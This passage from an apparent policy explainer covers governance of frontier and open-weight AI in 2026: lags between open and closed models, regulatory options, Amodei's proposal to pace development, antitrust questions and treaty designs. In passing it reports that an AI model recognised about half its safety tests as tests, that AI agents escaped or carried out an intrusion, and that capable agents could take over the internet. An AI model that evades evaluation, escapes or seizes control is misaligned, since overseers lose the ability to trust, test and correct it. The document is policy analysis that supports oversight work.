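The gap is widest after a little over three years. By then the leader is approaching the floor and gains less from each extra dollar, while the cheap developer is still far above it. After ten years the leader spends 336,000 times as much, but its advantage is less than half what it was at its peak.

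The conclusion depends on loss being a good measure of ability, which is the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 is far more capable. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their model describes learning from a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning or for models that train on data they generate themselves. They also point out that a tiny advantage can decide a contest such as a running race. The same applies to an attacker and a defender of the same network.

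The model also assumes that both developers benefit from the same algorithms. If leading laboratories kept their best methods secret, the low-budget developer's progress would be slower than 3.9-fold a year. With an older scaling law, the gap takes about ten years to peak instead of three.

The evidence so far is mixed. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, models that are cheap to run were catching up with the best, but models that are cheap to train showed no clear sign of doing so. Kimi K3 doesn't test the theory because a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is not low-budget.

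### What the law can still do

Governments can act before a developer publishes a model, when people run it, or at the point where someone would be harmed. Each option depends on the government being able to reach different people.

| Measure | Whose location matters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports before release | The developer's, or the market it serves | A developer elsewhere can publish first |
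| Rules for hosting companies | The host's | Small models run on private machines |
| Punishing misuse | The offender's | Many offenders are anonymous or abroad |
| Repairing software | The software maker's and its users' | Some users never install updates |
| Screening DNA orders | The seller's | Buyers look for a seller that doesn't screen |

An open model should be tested before release, while the developer can still hold it back. The tests should cover versions with the safeguards removed, because somebody will remove them. Moonshot's K3 shows how a government could find time for this. Moonshot offered the model online before publishing the weights, and officials released their assessment in between, on 23 July. A law could require such an interval, but neither Britain nor the United States had the power to make Moonshot wait for the results. The American government's voluntary testing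 framework leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The EU's AI Act covers open models but exempts providers from some duties if they publish their model under a free and open-source licence. These providers do not have to draw up the usual technical documentation or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The licence must also let people use, change and share the model freely, so some open-weight models probably do not qualify. Alibaba, for example, restricts commercial use of the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max.

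A more serious gap is that a capable open model can fall below the Act's compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, little more than half the threshold. Yet the model scored about as high as OpenAI's o3. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but it has to make that decision itself.

Rules for hosts would cover more of what happens after release. Few people own 64 specialised chips, so most users of the largest open models rent access from a company that runs them. A government could require these companies to verify large customers, look for signs of attacks and report serious incidents. Such rules would work for Chinese models as well as American ones, provided the government had jurisdiction over the host. They would not cover a criminal who ran a smaller model at home, and the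 models people can run at home become more capable each year.

Criminal law needs no new category for open models, since breaking into a hospital's computers is illegal whatever software the intruder used. As with other computer crimes, authorities can struggle to find the offender and to get another country to extradite them.

Better defences can reduce harm even when no one controls the model. Epoch AI reported in October that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the update containing them. A browser maker can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Faster delivery does little for a hospital that runs old software nobody updates.

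In DNA screening, companies that sell synthetic DNA compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. A determined buyer may split an order among several sellers or find one that does not check, so a rule in one country leaves a large gap. Screening still adds an obstacle, because someone who has downloaded a model must also obtain physical DNA.

### Should governments restrict publication?

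Openness has practical benefits, even for people who never handle the weights. Any cloud company can sell access to an open model, which pushes prices down. Hindustan Times found one selling DeepSeek's V4 Flash for $0.18 per million tokens when DeepSeek itself charged $0.28. Researchers can examine an open model's internals, and AISI's own staff need open weights for some of their safety work. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone else.

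Open models also make users less dependent on a few companies and on the governments that supervise them. The developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it. In 2026, some customers turned to Chinese alternatives because the US government's decisions about access to Fable and OpenAI's Sol were unpredictable. During OpenAI's intrusion in July, Hugging Face asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 instead.

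Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, takes this as evidence that open models can help stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls that overstated. He argues that a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a criminal gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Hugging Face employs skilled engineers who could use GLM at short notice, so its success is weak evidence about organisations without such engineers.

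The case for restriction is that publication cannot be reversed. A government that wrongly delays a harmless model can lift the delay, and people will have lost some months of use. It can do nothing about the copies of a dangerous model that it wrongly permitted. This justifies more caution about publishing weights than about launching a closed service, but only for models that add something dangerous to what people can already download.

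In July 2026 Semafor judged that Chinese open models did not yet appear capable of much damage and that enforcing a ban on them would be futile. The Firefox result three months later weakens the first judgement, but enforcing a ban still looks futile for any country acting alone. @IT mentions the argument that building a biological or nuclear weapon involves much greater practical obstacles than attacking software, so an open model that is dangerous in one field may add little danger in another.

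### What a delay is worth

A rule that cannot stop a capability from spreading may still delay the spread. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.

Suppose a closed model can exploit a flaw in the software of 1,000 hospitals, and the best open model will be able to do the same six months later. If the number of exposed hospitals halves every two months, 125 will still be exposed when the open model arrives. A rule that delayed the open model's release by two more months would reduce this to about 63. If repairs are slower and the number halves once a year, the same rule would reduce it from 707 to 630. The delay protects slightly more hospitals when repairs are slow, but ten times as many remain exposed. Faster repairs would therefore protect far more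 hospitals than a longer delay, and if nobody repairs anything, the rule only postpones the attacks.

Delaying a release also helps only if attackers can't already get an equally capable model. If the United States had held back Amazon's Ergo for two months, attackers would have lost little, because the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available. An American rule against publishing the weights of Fable or Sol would preserve the lag, but their developers already keep those weights secret. China has more influence over the lag because its companies publish the best open models. It has proposed restricting exports of technology from some models with at least 2 trillion parameters. If officials apply this to published weights, the restrictions could lengthen the lag more than any American rule on publication.

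Gundlach and colleagues call the period in which large developers are far ahead a "governance window". Trusted organisations can use this window to learn how powerful models behave and to design safeguards, but it also lets a small group gain power over everyone else. How much the public gains depends on who gets early access. If only large companies can use the best closed models, small hospitals get more time from a longer window but lack the means to use it.

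The current lag of a few months helps much less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Software makers can sometimes write and distribute a fix within days, but developing a vaccine and producing enough of it usually takes far longer than the lag. Governments would need DNA screening, disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment in place before a dangerous model appeared.

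## Proposals to slow AI development by agreement

Apart from export controls, which aim to slow other countries, none of the rules described so far limits how quickly developers may improve their models. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not call for an immediate one.

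### What Amodei proposed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

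Under the proposal, companies would keep training models but would take longer to make each one safe and secure, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the danger.

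The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

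The second step creates a legal problem, because an agreement among rivals to delay better products could break US antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", The Indian Express reports. The waiver would let rival laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

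Outside evaluators' work at Anthropic gives some idea of how well checks on such an agreement might work. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at the company. They reported on 5 November that development there, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Nobody without access to the company could have found this out. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying that it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

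Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, but METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company lets them in. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also points to personal ties. One of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A law could give evaluators a right of access, but it would also need rules about who may be an evaluator.

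### The replies

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety, but said any laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, Mondaq reports.

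OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver, and said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Whether companies need a waiver may depend on what they discuss. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. The same reasoning probably allows laboratories to share information about how their agents escaped. But as Mondaq points out, the 2014 statement does not settle whether competitors may agree on the pace of development or on release dates, which is what Amodei wants them to discuss.

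Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to put an antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill. By October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption", as Koenig (2026) describes it in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Such an exemption would cover considerably more than a narrow waiver for conversations.

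The European Commission gave two different answers. On 14 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that companies had to prove their services were safe and that compliance was an obligation, the Cypriot newspaper Politis reported. Two days later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the EU would bring the major laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could support their efforts to slow down (Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had already made much of Amodei's plan law. That is fair on risk assessment and outside evaluation, but the AI Act does not limit how fast companies can develop AI.

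### Why a six-week delay gains only days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

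The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The main reason is that Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep improving their algorithms and use the results when the run begins, which recovers most of the lost time. Competitors also keep working, so one company acting alone cannot delay the frontier by more than its lead. If Anthropic were two months ahead of its nearest rival and stopped all work for a year, the rival would reach Anthropic's next milestone two months later than Anthropic would have, and would then lead.

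Lifland's group expects more from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. If Anthropic kept doing this throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, the group's model predicts that AI would become able to do all such research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

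These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and the one for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. The group also wants a much longer pause, so it has a reason to find Anthropic's measures inadequate. But even without the model, it is plausible that a repeated wait achieves more than delaying a single training run, because each wait slows AI's work on improving its successor and the delays add up.

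OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on shared limits based partly on perplexity. Such limits would prevent a rival from taking the lead while others slow down, provided the rival kept to them too.

OpenAI's rules show why AI companies might not slow down on their own. Its 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then told the company that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of their tests as tests, but OpenAI released it anyway.

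### What only governments can supply

A government can give companies legal permission to coordinate, but a promise by the FTC or the Justice Department not to sue would not fully protect them. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust cases, and private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses, have already begun to sue. Only Congress can grant a full exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explores how US antitrust policy could allow joint safety work.

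Congress could also set the pace of development by law, so that companies would not need to agree on one. Amodei's first essay calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, because it covers those that would not cooperate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a much better model could help build its successors. The law would also let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

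A law can penalize a company that breaks an agreement, as with the fine in the earlier example of two racing firms. Evaluators can report that a company has broken an agreement, but they cannot penalize it.

Legislators would still have to decide what to limit. Amodei wants to stop a model when its safeguards are no longer adequate for its capabilities. Lifland's group prefers a cap on the computing power a company may use for AI research. Amodei's test addresses the danger more directly, but Astra's testers could not make the judgement it requires. Officials can measure computing power, although better algorithms would let companies do more research under the same cap.

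Only governments can make agreements with other states, and such agreements matter more the longer a slowdown has to last. Amodei wants an extra year or two, yet he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even a slowdown that short could use up the American lead unless something also slowed China, and he relies partly on tighter export controls to do that. Lifland's group expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, so it thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

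### Four international designs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. In 2023, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that superintelligence would eventually need a similar agency with the power to inspect systems and require audits. The other proposals differ in what they restrict and whose participation they require.

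| Design | What inspectors verify | How | Who must join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency like the IAEA | Developers follow agreed safety standards | Visits to data centres, audits, tests of models | States with frontier developers |
| Non-proliferation treaty | States without frontier AI do not build it, and the others do not supply the means | Export records, chip registers, inspections | Those states, the AI powers and the chipmaking countries |
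| Compute-based pause | Nobody trains a model, or does AI research, above a set amount of compute | Chip counts, location checks, power use, inspections | The United States, China and countries that host their chips |
| Technology Stability Board | Models behave as intended before release | Shared tests and standards | Willing states at first, but the United States for access to most leading models |

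A non-proliferation treaty would need to offer something to the states that gave up frontier AI. The 1968 nuclear treaty promised states without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power, and committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. An AI treaty might guarantee access to the best models. Few governments would accept that if the supplier could cut them off, as happened to Britain in September when its testers lost access to new American models.

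Under the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", a version of the pause, the United States and China would stop frontier research for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. The article calls some of the plan's methods for catching cheats "pretty far-out". A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, would cap training runs, track chips and ban some research outright. The research ban is the hardest part to verify, because a small team can develop an algorithm without a large data centre.

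Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a Technology Stability Board in September. He based it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes non-binding recommendations to its members. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would test models before release to see whether they do what they are supposed to, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. This design is the easiest to start because a few countries could pool their existing safety institutes, but it would not slow AI development unless its members agreed to act on the test results.

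### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear inspection works partly because bombs need scarce materials that only large facilities can produce. Frontier training also depends on scarce advanced chips and on data centers that use enough electricity for outsiders to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has no comparable bottleneck is therefore too strong for the largest training runs, though it is right about finished models, which anyone with the weights can copy.

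The amount of material inspectors have to find is also much less stable for AI than for nuclear weapons. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and a better algorithm would barely change that amount. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 35,000 H100 chips running for 100 days. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, about 970 chips could do it in the same time after two years. After three years, about 160 would be enough, and inspectors would have to look for a server room instead of a large data centre.

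Nuclear inspectors can also wipe a surface and find microscopic particles of enriched uranium long after enrichment has stopped. A chip carries no such trace of the model it trained, so AI inspectors would depend on records and on monitoring chips while they run.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a poor precedent because it let five countries keep their weapons and made the others accept inspections, whereas an agreement to slow AI would have to restrain the leading countries. American and Soviet arms control is a closer parallel. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country, an arrangement similar to embedding evaluators in AI companies. But inspectors at a gate can check for missiles leaving a plant more easily than they can detect model weights being sent over a network.

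Even the nuclear non-proliferation system has failed at times. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. An AI agreement with a similar record might delay advanced AI by many years, but a single violation could matter more than in the nuclear case if the violator could copy its model freely or use it to build a better one.

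### The state of the talks

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it does not limit what either country builds.

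Trump said after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and claimed it was at least a year ahead of China (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Alberto reports that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude the country from global governance. Amodei does want to restrict China's access to chips, so Beijing would be negotiating a slower pace with a country that was also trying to keep it behind.

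Twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, said at the United Nations on 22 September that states should explore creating an institution to set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI reached agreed capability thresholds. The same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

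Canada has raised its proposed global AI safety board with ministers from the G7 and the G20. On 3 December Solomon called the board urgent but would not say whether it was definitely going ahead (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). Uuk reports that the EU is pursuing a global agreement in the G7, the G20 and the UN, and that von der Leyen sees an opening in the new Democratic Congress. Congress can pass domestic limits and put pressure on the president, but it cannot negotiate a treaty without him.

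### Cheating, power and lost benefits

A pause could favour whichever side cheats. The risk depends on the size of the lead and the scale of the cheating. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and both countries agree to stop for two years. If China secretly continues at a tenth of its normal pace, it gains 2.4 months and is still behind. At half its normal pace, it gains a year and takes the lead. Inspectors could therefore miss a small secret project without the United States losing its lead, but they would have to catch a large one. A longer pause would need better inspectors, because over four years China could catch up at less than a fifth of its normal pace. China would also want assurance that American laboratories were not cheating.

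Critics also expect a slowdown to concentrate power. The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel that would benefit Anthropic and burden newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked for a slowdown. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

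These are good reasons not to let the companies set the pace in private. They are weaker objections to a public law that limits only frontier development, since smaller firms could keep working and narrow the gap. A complete halt, by contrast, would freeze the companies' current ranking. It would also give governments great power over a few companies, including the power to exempt favoured firms or their own armed forces.

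The last objection is that people would wait longer for AI's benefits. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose a million people would die because a year's delay made cures arrive later, but the delay also made a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people less likely. The delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.0125 percentage points. That threshold is so low that the argument is mainly about whether catastrophe is a serious possibility and whether the extra time would make it less likely. The extra time would help only if companies used it to learn how to control their models.

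A slowdown would also leave existing AI available. Semafor argues that current models could support years of innovation and economic growth, given enough data centres. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, from the Institute for Progress, recommends building the ability to slow development before deciding whether to use it, and choosing measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. Some of that preparation must begin early because tools such as secure meters on chips are still years away.
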